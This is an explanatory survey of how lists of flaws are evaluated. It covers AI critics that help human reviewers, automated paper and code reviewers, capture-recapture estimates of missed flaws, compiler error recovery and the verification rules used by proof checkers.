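A list of flaws can miss real ones and include false ones. The false ones are easier to count, because someone can check each item on the list. Counting the missed ones requires a complete list of the flaws, which nobody has for most real work. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviews of machine-learning papers, calls the number of flaws in a manuscript "unobservable".

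### Substitutes for the true list

Many researchers test a checker by adding errors to work they believe is sound and counting how many it reports. This measures recall on the planted errors but gives little information about precision, because a checker that objects to an unaltered passage may have invented a problem or found a real one that was there all along. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in research papers, note in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that only expert annotation could separate these cases.

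Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A language model wrote the errors for Nguyen and colleagues, so they may be of a kind that other language models tend to notice. The researchers inspected 40 of them and judged only 33 to be valid errors, with 2 harmless and 5 ambiguous.

Other researchers reuse flaws that someone has already found, such as those described in retraction notes. These flaws are natural, but a paper usually has others that are not known. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automated reviewers on withdrawn papers and found that some reviews correctly identified a problem other than the one in the authors' retraction note. A strict scorer would count such a review as missing the error.

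Loc and colleagues pool the flaws that any human or automated reviewer raised about a paper. A language model then checks each one against the manuscript and discards those it finds invalid. A reviewer's recall is the share of the pool that the reviewer found. This method gives credit for flaws that no human noticed, but the pool can't contain flaws that everyone missed, so true recall is probably lower. Of the human-reported flaws in the pool, 83.6% were each raised by only one human reviewer, which suggests that another reviewer would have added more.

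A judge can also compare two lists without a reference list and say which is better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warn that style affects these preferences, and that judges may struggle to verify obscure claims or to notice important flaws that a list omits. Their raters often disagreed about which list was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

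### Critics that help people find flaws

Research on AI critics began with the hope that a model could point out flaws people would otherwise miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could, alone or with eight model-written criticisms to choose from. People with this help found about 50% more criticisms.

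Some of the summaries contained a deliberate, hard-to-see flaw. People were told to take enough time to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, but those working alone found only 27% of the deliberate flaws, while those with help found 45%. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.96, with little loss of precision.

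Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. A model's list may therefore omit flaws that the model could have recognised.

McAleese and colleagues extended this work to code. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to quote parts of a program and comment on what was wrong with them. They tested it on two kinds of bug, inserted and detected. Contractors made the inserted bugs by editing code written by ChatGPT. They recorded what they had broken and checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a human rater had already noticed. Inserted bugs were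 more severe on average and harder for people to find.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think three things explain most of the gap, in decreasing order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge they needed, and faced some bugs that were hard to spot.

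On the detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT raised fewer nitpicks and fake problems than ChatGPT, but both models raised far more than people did.

The researchers also gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a starting point. These reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but their critiques weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so they mainly improved the precision of the model's list.

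In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a human rater had called flawless. People rechecked the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison shows that the critic was good at choosing which answers to recheck. It doesn't show how much the critic's comments helped people see the flaws, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group.

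CriticGPT's successes were on short programs. An early version didn't significantly help contractors choose which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct.

### A search that sets the length of the list

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a particular bug, and also more likely to include a nitpick or a fake problem. They used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It relies on a reward model, which they had trained to predict how highly people would rate a critique. The search works as follows:

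1. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the code, so that it has to comment on something. It samples four critiques in this way.
2. The reward model scores the critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. It then forces the critic to begin another quotation, and samples four continuations of each.
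4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds of sampling. The first round gives 4 critiques and the other three give 8 each, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, it chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quotations

λ is the bonus added to a critique's reward score for each comment. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0, and one with five comments scores 0.4 because some of the extra comments are doubtful. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program picks the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one.

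McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which led CriticGPT to make two, three, four or five comments on average. Higher values produced more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims. A user can therefore choose the balance between the two without retraining the critic. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for collecting training data. The human-model teams made fewer spurious claims than the model alone at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

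Later researchers have tried to improve the critic. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that training a model on example critiques wasn't enough to make its critiques of maths solutions comprehensive. Reinforcement learning helped when it rewarded both correct verdicts and critiques that led another model to improve its solution. Others audit the same code repeatedly, which can find flaws that a single audit misses, or use meta-verification to remove reported flaws that don't exist.

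### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two people check the same work separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws. Since she found 10, there should be about 20 in total. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimate is

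N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. The formula fails if the lists share no flaws, because m is then zero. A common correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 here. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this correction for links between parts of a formal proof.

The method doesn't require the two reviewers to be equally skilled, but it assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than a flaw the first one missed. This is often false, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 20% chance of finding each hard one.

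| Flaws | Number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 13.6 |

The estimate is 20 × 20 / 13.6 = 29.4 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 26.4 on average, so they would conclude that about 3 remain when the true number is nearly 14. If neither reviewer could see the hard flaws at all, those flaws would not affect the estimate.

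Different language models can miss many of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same review system with six models, each of which found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If the models had missed errors independently, all six would have missed only about 0.7% of them, but they missed 16.7%. Some of the planted errors that all six missed may not have been real errors, but the audit suggests that this can't explain the whole gap.

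False alarms usually push the estimate the other way. Suppose two flaws on each list in the first example are imaginary, and none of the four is on both lists. The real counts are then 10 and 8, with 6 in common, so the estimate should be 13.3 instead of 20. Before applying the formula, someone has to remove the false items and decide which differently worded items describe the same flaw.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* points out that nobody knew how many defects the reviewed documents actually contained, so nobody could check the estimates. Later studies compared many versions of the method, but on fairly small datasets.

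*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, which is more than most teams can spare. Having more inspectors also makes it possible to relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that found three estimators most effective in software engineering. Two allow some bugs to be harder to find than others, and one allows inspectors to differ in skill.

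For released software, the number of remaining bugs may matter less than how often users will run into them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses a sample of n encounters with bugs to estimate the chance that the next encounter involves a bug nobody has seen. The estimate is s/n, where s is the number of bugs that appear exactly once in the sample, and on average it is too high. In simulations with 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The paper used simulated bugs because real bug reports don't record how many users ran into each one.

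### Errors in scientific papers

Human referees miss most planted errors. In one experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* also describes an experiment with nine planted errors, in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

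*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test that gave language models 13 short computer science papers, each with one planted error. The models found 7 of the errors. They did worse when asked for a general review than when asked specifically for errors.

Larger tests followed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) produced 713 flawed papers by having models insert into each one an error that broke one of its main claims. It discarded errors that the same model could find again, so the test is harder than an ordinary sample of errors would be.

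Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured precision and recall separately. Their checker uses GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, then again to remove false positives. To measure precision, they checked every flaw it reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 out of 316. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested PAT on 29 proof errors from the collection by Son and colleagues. The table compares it with the other checkers, including Reviewer2 and CycleReviewer, two automated reviewers from PRISM.

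| Checker | Errors used to measure recall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Son and colleagues) | 91 acknowledged errors | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5, up to ten passages (Xi and colleagues) | 713 planted errors | 39.1% | not measured |
| GPT-5 with a second check (Bianchi and colleagues) | 90 planted mistakes | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| PAT (Jayaram and colleagues) | 29 acknowledged proof errors | 89.7% | not measured |
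| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 (Nguyen and colleagues) | planted errors in 24 papers | 71.6% | not measured |
| Reviewer2 (Loc and colleagues) | pooled critical flaws in 600 papers | 64.4% | about 96% |
| CycleReviewer (Loc and colleagues) | pooled critical flaws in 600 papers | 22.3% | about 84% |

Human reviews found 31.1% of the critical flaws in the pool used to test Reviewer2. The precision figures for the two automated reviewers are probably too high, because the model that verified the flaws tended to accept them, especially generic ones.

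The precision figures of 6.1% and 83.2% measure different things. Son and colleagues counted a reported error as false unless it matched one that the paper's authors had acknowledged. The scores imply that o3 reported nearly four errors per paper, while the papers had about 1.1 acknowledged errors each, so its precision would have been below 30% even if every error it reported had been real. Son and colleagues say their case studies make it unlikely that the models found many genuine errors beyond the acknowledged ones, and experts found that some of the models' objections resembled students' misunderstandings. But Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four mistakes per paper in their sample, most of them minor, so it isn't safe to assume that a published paper has only one.

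The recall figures aren't directly comparable either. The grader behind PAT's 89.7% accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, while Son and colleagues also required the location to match. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind PAT, found 55.2% of the errors under PAT's lenient grading, so PAT's extra computation accounts for the other 34.5 points.

List length also affects recall. In Xi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 19.2% of the errors with its three highest-ranked passages and 39.1% with its top ten. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, a commercial system that reports only a few high-priority problems found 26.5% of the planted errors, while the best system found 71.6%. Such a system may still give useful advice, since it isn't meant to list every problem.

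A longer list gives its reader more to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that they include a critical error. After ten readings, someone has to sift through about 100 reported problems to find one critical error.

User reports suggest that false alarms are still common. Jayaram and colleagues offered PAT to authors before two computer science conferences and surveyed them afterwards. More than 90% of respondents at each conference called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at one and 65% at the other said that it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors evidently put up with a fair number of false alarms when a list also contains something valuable. At the second conference, 35% of respondents said that PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour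 to fix. The respondents may have been more enthusiastic than most authors, since fewer than 900 answered and the tool had reviewed over 4,700 papers.

Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, and users cast 407 positive and 283 negative votes on its comments. A language model sorted the negative votes by likely cause and attributed 38.5% to false alarms, 22.3% to correct comments that the author had dismissed, 17.3% to nitpicks and 15.2% to unreasonable requests for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures can't show what share of all the comments is correct.

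A checker that looks hard enough will find something to report in almost every paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and the rate depended more on the model than on the journal. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers. People checked a sample of its reports and found most of them correct, but a reader learns very little from knowing only that a paper contains a mistake, because nearly every paper does.

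Severity ratings are more useful for telling papers apart. The same checker found a potentially substantive mistake, one that might change a result or mislead a reader, in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published. But the checker is less reliable at rating mistakes than at finding them. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it called 76 substantive and the human reviewers called 86 substantive, with only 62 in both groups.

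## What do code reviewers need to report?

Programmers were writing lists of flaws long before language models could, partly because a program often has no obvious first error. In an online shop's checkout code, for example, one file might calculate the delivery charge and another apply discount codes. Later errors in a proof often follow from earlier ones, but mistakes in these two files would be unrelated, and a reviewer could read the files in either order. Running the program puts its instructions in order, but that order depends on the customer, since the discount file doesn't run for someone without a discount code.

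Faults can still affect each other when the program runs. Al-Bataineh, in *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025), describes four ways in which two faults can be related:

- Independence: each fault causes the same failure whether or not the other is present.
- Masking: one fault causes a failure that hides the effects of the other.
- Synergy: the two faults together cause a failure that neither causes alone.
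- Cascading: one fault sends the program into code that it wouldn't otherwise have run, and that code contains the other fault.

The most important consideration when choosing what to report is masking, where one fault hides another. In Al-Bataineh's example, a program crashes early because it tries to use a value that doesn't exist. Later code fails to check its input, but the tests can't reveal this because the program never gets that far. Fixing the crash makes the tests fail in a new way, so an automatic repair tool may wrongly reject the fix. A person reading the code can report both faults at once because they can read past the line that crashes.

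Tools that rely on tests are better at finding one fault than at listing them all. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) surveys tools that rank parts of a program by how suspicious they look, given which tests pass and fail. It describes an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Jones in which extra faults made such tools only 2% less effective at finding a first fault. But as the number of faults grew, the others became harder to find, and some became impossible to locate.

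### Compilers that stop and compilers that carry on

A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and it must reject code that breaks the grammar of the programming language. It can stop at the first such syntax error or try to report them all. Stopping avoids later messages that might be wrong, but a programmer who has made five syntax errors needs five runs to see them. Bright (2010), in *Improving Compiler Error Messages*, calls stopping at the first error "adequate for a hobby compiler" and says that professional users expect much better.

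To continue past an error, a compiler needs error recovery, a way to make sense of the text that follows. A bad guess can produce a cascade of spurious messages. For example, a Java programmer might type "int x y;", leaving out the comma between two variable names. The standard compiler guesses that a semicolon is missing before the y and reports that. This guess then causes a second error, because y by itself isn't a valid statement.

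Diekmann and Tratt (2018), in *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers*, measured how common such cascades are. They compared two methods of recovery. The traditional one, panic mode, skips text until it reaches something it can process. Their own method, CPCT+, works as follows:

1. At the error, it searches for all the cheapest repairs that insert or delete words or symbols. For "int x y;" these are deleting the y, inserting a comma and inserting an equals sign.
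2. It tests how far each repair would let it read on without another error, up to 250 words or symbols.
3. It reports the repairs that get furthest, applies one of them and continues.

They ran both methods on 200,000 Java files with syntax errors, along with a version of CPCT+ that chose the repairs that let the parser continue the shortest distance.

| Recovery method | Error locations reported | Average per file | Share of input skipped |
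|---|---|---|---|
| Panic mode | 981,628 | 4.9 | 3.72% |
| CPCT+ | 435,823 | 2.2 | 0.31% |
| CPCT+ with the worst repairs | 574,935 | 2.9 | 0.41% |

Every file had at least one real error, but nobody knows how many of the reported errors were real. Diekmann and Tratt point out that a method could get the lowest possible count, 200,000, by ignoring everything after the first error in each file. CPCT+ didn't do this, since it skipped much less of the input than panic mode. So probably more than half of the locations that panic mode reported were spurious. CPCT+ is also fast enough for everyday use. It typically took about a quarter of a millisecond per file, although it failed to repair 1.6% of files within half a second.

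According to Diekmann and Tratt, programmers quickly learn to trust only the location of the first error. Ignoring later errors also affects research on common mistakes. In *Fix the First, Ignore the Rest* (2018), Becker, Murray and Tao analysed over 21 million compiler messages and found that the ranking of the most frequent errors changed when they counted only the first message from each compilation.

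Whether one error message is enough depends on how long the next check takes. In a 1997 post to a forum for compiler writers, Fernandez quotes James Kanze as preferring one correct message to several doubtful ones, provided that recompiling was fast. If recompiling takes two seconds, finding five errors one at a time means ten seconds of waiting.

Bright describes how a compiler can continue after an error without guessing. If a program contains "z = x + y" but never defines y, the compiler reports y, then marks the sum and z as errors. It reports nothing further about anything that depends on them, but still checks the rest of the program. This avoids reporting inherited errors, but the compiler may also miss a separate mistake in an expression that uses a faulty value. The programmer will see that mistake only after fixing the first.

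### From full inspections to blocking comments

A person may take a day to review a new version, so reporting one error at a time would cause much longer delays than it does with a compiler. In IBM's formal inspections, the team instead recorded every error it could find. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) recommends a team of a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They study the material separately, then meet, and one of them, usually the coder, talks the others through every piece of logic and every branch.

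When someone finds an error, the moderator writes down its type, its severity (major or minor), and whether something is missing, wrong or superfluous. The moderator also notes a solution if it is obvious, but the team moves on without looking for one, because Fagan thinks teams work best with a single objective at a time. One sample list includes a major error, using the wrong variable while counting the spaces before a name, and a minor one, a redundant check for a space. The author has to resolve every item. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

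At Aetna, an insurance company, inspections of a program with 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later tests found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82% of all the errors found. Inspections of one piece of systems software caught about two thirds. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines of systems code an hour, four people would need 27 person-hours of meetings to inspect a thousand lines, plus preparation time.

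A full list also helps managers decide which modules need more testing or a complete rewrite. Fagan ranks modules by errors per thousand lines to make this decision. If inspections usually find half of the errors and a team finds ten in a module, he estimates that ten remain. This estimate is simpler than capture-recapture, but it works only if the team knows what share of errors it usually finds. First-error reports would be useless here because every faulty module would have a count of one.

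Most teams today review each proposed change before merging it into the main program. A reviewer usually works alone, comments on a few points, and either approves the change or asks for corrections first. The reviewer's list of comments is shorter than Fagan's, and the most important information in it is which comments block the merge. The author can leave a suggestion about a variable name for later, but must address a comment about lost customer data before merging.

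Companies have automated the approval of some changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score, a language model's review and automatic checks. It merges low-risk changes that pass and sends riskier ones to people. Its approval rate is 60.31%, and engineers later undo the changes it merges a third as often as other changes. Since RADAR handles the safer changes, some of that difference would exist even if its review caught nothing.

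### Reading the same program eight times

A reviewer that finds few faults on one reading might find more on a second. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on short Python programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 problems. Each problem had visible tests, which the reviewing model was also given, and hidden tests, which it wasn't. Programs that passed the visible tests counted as correct if they also passed the hidden ones, and as defective if they didn't. Dong drew a sample of 150 from the resulting 110 defective and 910 correct programs.

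The main reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, listed its findings and graded each one as a blocker or advisory. A program counted as flagged if at least one reading produced a blocker. The last row of the table adds readings by Haiku and GPT-6 Astra.

| Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, from three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |

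(Dong doesn't give the 4.5% directly, but it follows from the reported ratio of recall gained to false alarms gained.)

Eight readings helped much less than they would have if every fault had been equally easy to find. With a 10.7% chance of success each time, eight independent readings would have caught

1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 1 − 0.893⁸ ≈ 60%

of the defective programs, which is twice the actual figure. The published numbers also show where the readings went. The eight readings flagged defective programs 94 times in total, but these flags fell on only 33 programs. Of these, 17 had a single flag, while the other 16 were flagged nearly five times each on average. The remaining 77 programs never received a flag.

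So the reviewer kept finding the same faults. Its readings of any given program may still have been independent, because this overlap could arise if some faults were easy to notice and others very hard. The eighth reading raised recall by 1.93 percentage points, so recall was still rising slowly when Dong stopped.

Because most of the programs were correct, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. Applied to all 1,020 programs, the eight-reading rates would give 33 flags on defective programs and about 146 on correct ones, a precision of 18%. Precision would be about 22% with a single reading and about 14% with the three families together. The programs had already passed their visible tests, so a reviewer would presumably do better on untested code with more obvious faults.

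Some flags on "correct" programs may also point to real faults that the hidden tests don't cover. When Dong repeated the eight readings on the same 150 programs, 20 were flagged. Another model extracted the specific inputs mentioned in the findings, and Dong compared each program's output on those inputs with that of a reference solution. The outputs differed for 2 programs and agreed for 9, and the findings on the other 9 gave no usable input.

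Many of the missed faults may have been impossible to find by reading. All twenty readings missed 57 of the defective programs. For 44 of these, two models judged that the problem description didn't make clear what the hidden tests required. That estimate is rough, since Dong added it after seeing the results and one of the judges was the AI agent that ran the study. But it fits a common problem in code review, where reviewers often have to guess what the author meant the program to do.

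#### Blocking rules and instructions

The rule for turning findings into a verdict had a very large effect. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, again over eight readings, first counting only blockers and then counting findings of any severity.

| Reviewer | What counts as a flag | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | blockers only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
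| GPT-5.6 Terra | any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | blockers only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet looks almost useless if only blockers count, but it flags far more of the defective programs than Terra if every finding counts. It evidently graded its findings on many of these programs as advisory. Keeping the whole list lets someone change the blocking rule later, which isn't possible if only the verdict was recorded. The comparison doesn't show which model is the better reviewer, because their false alarm rates differ and Dong ran Sonnet with a setting that made its readings nearly identical. A flag also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the fault that made the hidden tests fail.

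The reviewer's instructions also affect how many defects it finds. When Dong told Terra to look for what the visible tests don't cover, over eight readings it flagged 60.9% of the defective programs and 36.7% of the correct ones. That one added sentence raised recall more than pooling three model families did, with about the same false alarm rate. In a separate experiment, the author model revised its program once after the review. There, the added sentence raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1.

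Dong also tested how the task description affects a reviewer, using scientific programs from the SciCode collection. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, Terra flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because one step didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt presented the single step as the task, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%, and balanced F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.68 on the same programs.

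Automatic checks can catch some faults without a model. Dong's system blocks any work that fails an automatic check, whatever the model's verdict. One check compares every number in a scientific report with the file it came from. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in both the report and its files. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the correct result from the code.

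### What authors act on

A deployed reviewer has to be worth its readers' time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the one that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding system, and runs on every change its own engineers propose. They accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers bypass a noisy tool. The aim is to make comments with the highest expected value:

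P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 minutes in lost time and trust. If catching the bug would save 60 minutes and the comment has probability p of being correct, the comment is worth making when 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 15/70 ≈ 21%. If catching the bug would save only 6 minutes, p has to exceed 15/16 ≈ 94%. If it would save less than 5 minutes, the comment is never worth making. A reviewer that follows this rule should report a possible data loss even when it is very unsure, but a small flaw only when it is nearly certain.

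Users can adjust this trade-off by asking the reviewer for only the most critical and certain problems or for as many findings as possible. When the model could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For training models to write code, OpenAI prefers a checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, even if it also raises false alarms, because no developer has to read its findings.

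Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, a much higher rate than for earlier tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied AI reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that even their valid comments seldom led to changes. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they addressed a specific block of code or consisted mostly of code. Developers ignored most general comments on the whole change. The reported figures are higher for two industrial deployments. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that developers used for a week, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites results from Beko, an appliance maker.

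| Reviewer | What counts as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| People on GitHub | a valid comment led to a code change | 60% |
| AI tools on GitHub | a valid comment led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Codex reviewer | the author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Security reviewer, one production line | the developer accepted the comment | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |
| AI reviewer at Beko | the comment was marked as resolved | 73.8% |

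These shares don't measure precision. An author can ignore a correct comment about something trivial, or make a needless change to get the code merged. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. Beko's figure is especially hard to interpret, because an author may be able to close a discussion without changing anything. The security reviewer's figures come from the better of two production lines.

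OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) estimates the precision and recall of the company's code review bot by checking which suggestions programmers adopt. A language model lists every suggestion that people and the bot made about a change, and notes which ones the final code reflects. The bot's precision is the share of its suggestions that programmers adopted, and its recall is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. This method is practical because it needs no expert labels, but its recall estimate leaves out faults that neither the bot nor any person noticed.

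Developers often blame missing context for wrong comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% pointed to unwritten knowledge about the project and 28% to code or documents outside the proposed change. To improve precision, 55% gave the reviewer instructions specific to their project or team, and 46% gave it access to more code or documentation. Some also added lessons from human feedback to the instructions after each review.

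The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on changes that people wrote. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat the lack of comments on the other 64% of Codex's changes as a guarantee. They measured the reviewer's recall only on problems that people had already confirmed, so the number of faults left in the changes it passes is unknown.

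## How do proof checkers turn a list of flaws into a verdict?

A proof is valid only if every step it depends on is valid, so a single fatal error is enough to reject it. Anyone who doubts the rejection can check that step. Accepting the proof means claiming that no step contains such an error, and checking any one step can't confirm that.

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many copies of a model write and review long mathematical proofs. When reviews of the same proof disagree, the system merges the objections and removes duplicates rather than counting votes. A single concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it. The final review also lists the section where each defect occurs, or both sections if one misuses a result from the other.

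Lin and colleagues used a vote to choose between two finished proofs of the same theorem. They submitted the first proof if it was judged correct in at least five of eight critiques, and the second otherwise. On a benchmark of research-level theorems, 71% of the chosen proofs were correct, compared with 55% for the better of the two sets alone. A vote is reasonable there because they had to submit one of the two proofs.

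### Which steps to check after an error

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, published the full prompt for a checker that produces both a list and a verdict. The same model writes a proof, checks it and revises it. With each of three models, this procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker's instructions come down to six rules:

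1. Look for flaws and don't repair them. A proof that reaches the right answer by guesswork or with gaps in its argument doesn't count as correct.
2. Go through the whole proof step by step and give a reason for each judgement, briefly for sound steps and in detail for flawed ones.
3. Classify each flaw as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error, such as a fallacy or a miscalculation, breaks the chain of logic. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete.
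4. After a critical error, skip the steps that rely on it, but check any part of the proof that is independent of it, such as a separate case.
5. After a justification gap, assume that the step's conclusion is true and check everything that follows.
6. Write a one-sentence verdict, then a list of every flaw with a quotation and its class, then the step-by-step log.

Here is a short flawed proof that n³ + 5n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n:

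1. n³ + 5n = n(n² + 5), so it is enough to show that this product is divisible by 2 and by 3.
2. The factor n² + 5 is always even.
3. Since one factor is even, the product is a multiple of 4, and so of 2.
4. If n isn't a multiple of 3, then n² is one more than a multiple of 3.
5. In that case n² + 5 is a multiple of 3, because 1 + 5 = 6. If n is a multiple of 3, so is the product.
6. The product is therefore divisible by 2 and by 3, and so by 6.

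| Step | What the checker does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes it | the factorisation is right |
| 2 | reports a critical error | n = 2 gives 9, which is odd |
| 3 | skips it | it relies on step 2 |
| 4 | reports a justification gap | the claim is true, but the proof gives no reason |
| 5 | passes it | it follows if step 4 is true |
| 6 | skips it | it relies on step 3 |

The verdict is "invalid", and the list contains steps 2 and 4. A checker that stopped at the first error would have missed step 4. But the list is still incomplete, because step 3 contains an error of its own that the checker never looked at. One even factor doesn't make a product a multiple of 4. For n = 1, for example, the product is 6. If the author repairs step 2 by writing that either n or n² + 5 is even, the checker won't find the mistake in step 3 until the next round.

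So the checker applies the stopping rule after a critical error, but only to the line of argument that the error affects. After a gap, it follows the examiner's carried-forward rule. Some flaws fit neither class. A mistyped letter, like the q in the proof about p² − 1, is false as written but doesn't break the argument. The prompt also doesn't separate major gaps from minor ones, although Huang and Yang point out that a major gap can invalidate a proof while a minor one may just be concise writing.

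After each check, the model can review the list and delete mistaken objections before it revises the proof. If it disagrees with an objection while revising, it is encouraged to rewrite the passage to prevent another misreading. The procedure runs the checker five times and accepts the proof only if it passes every time.

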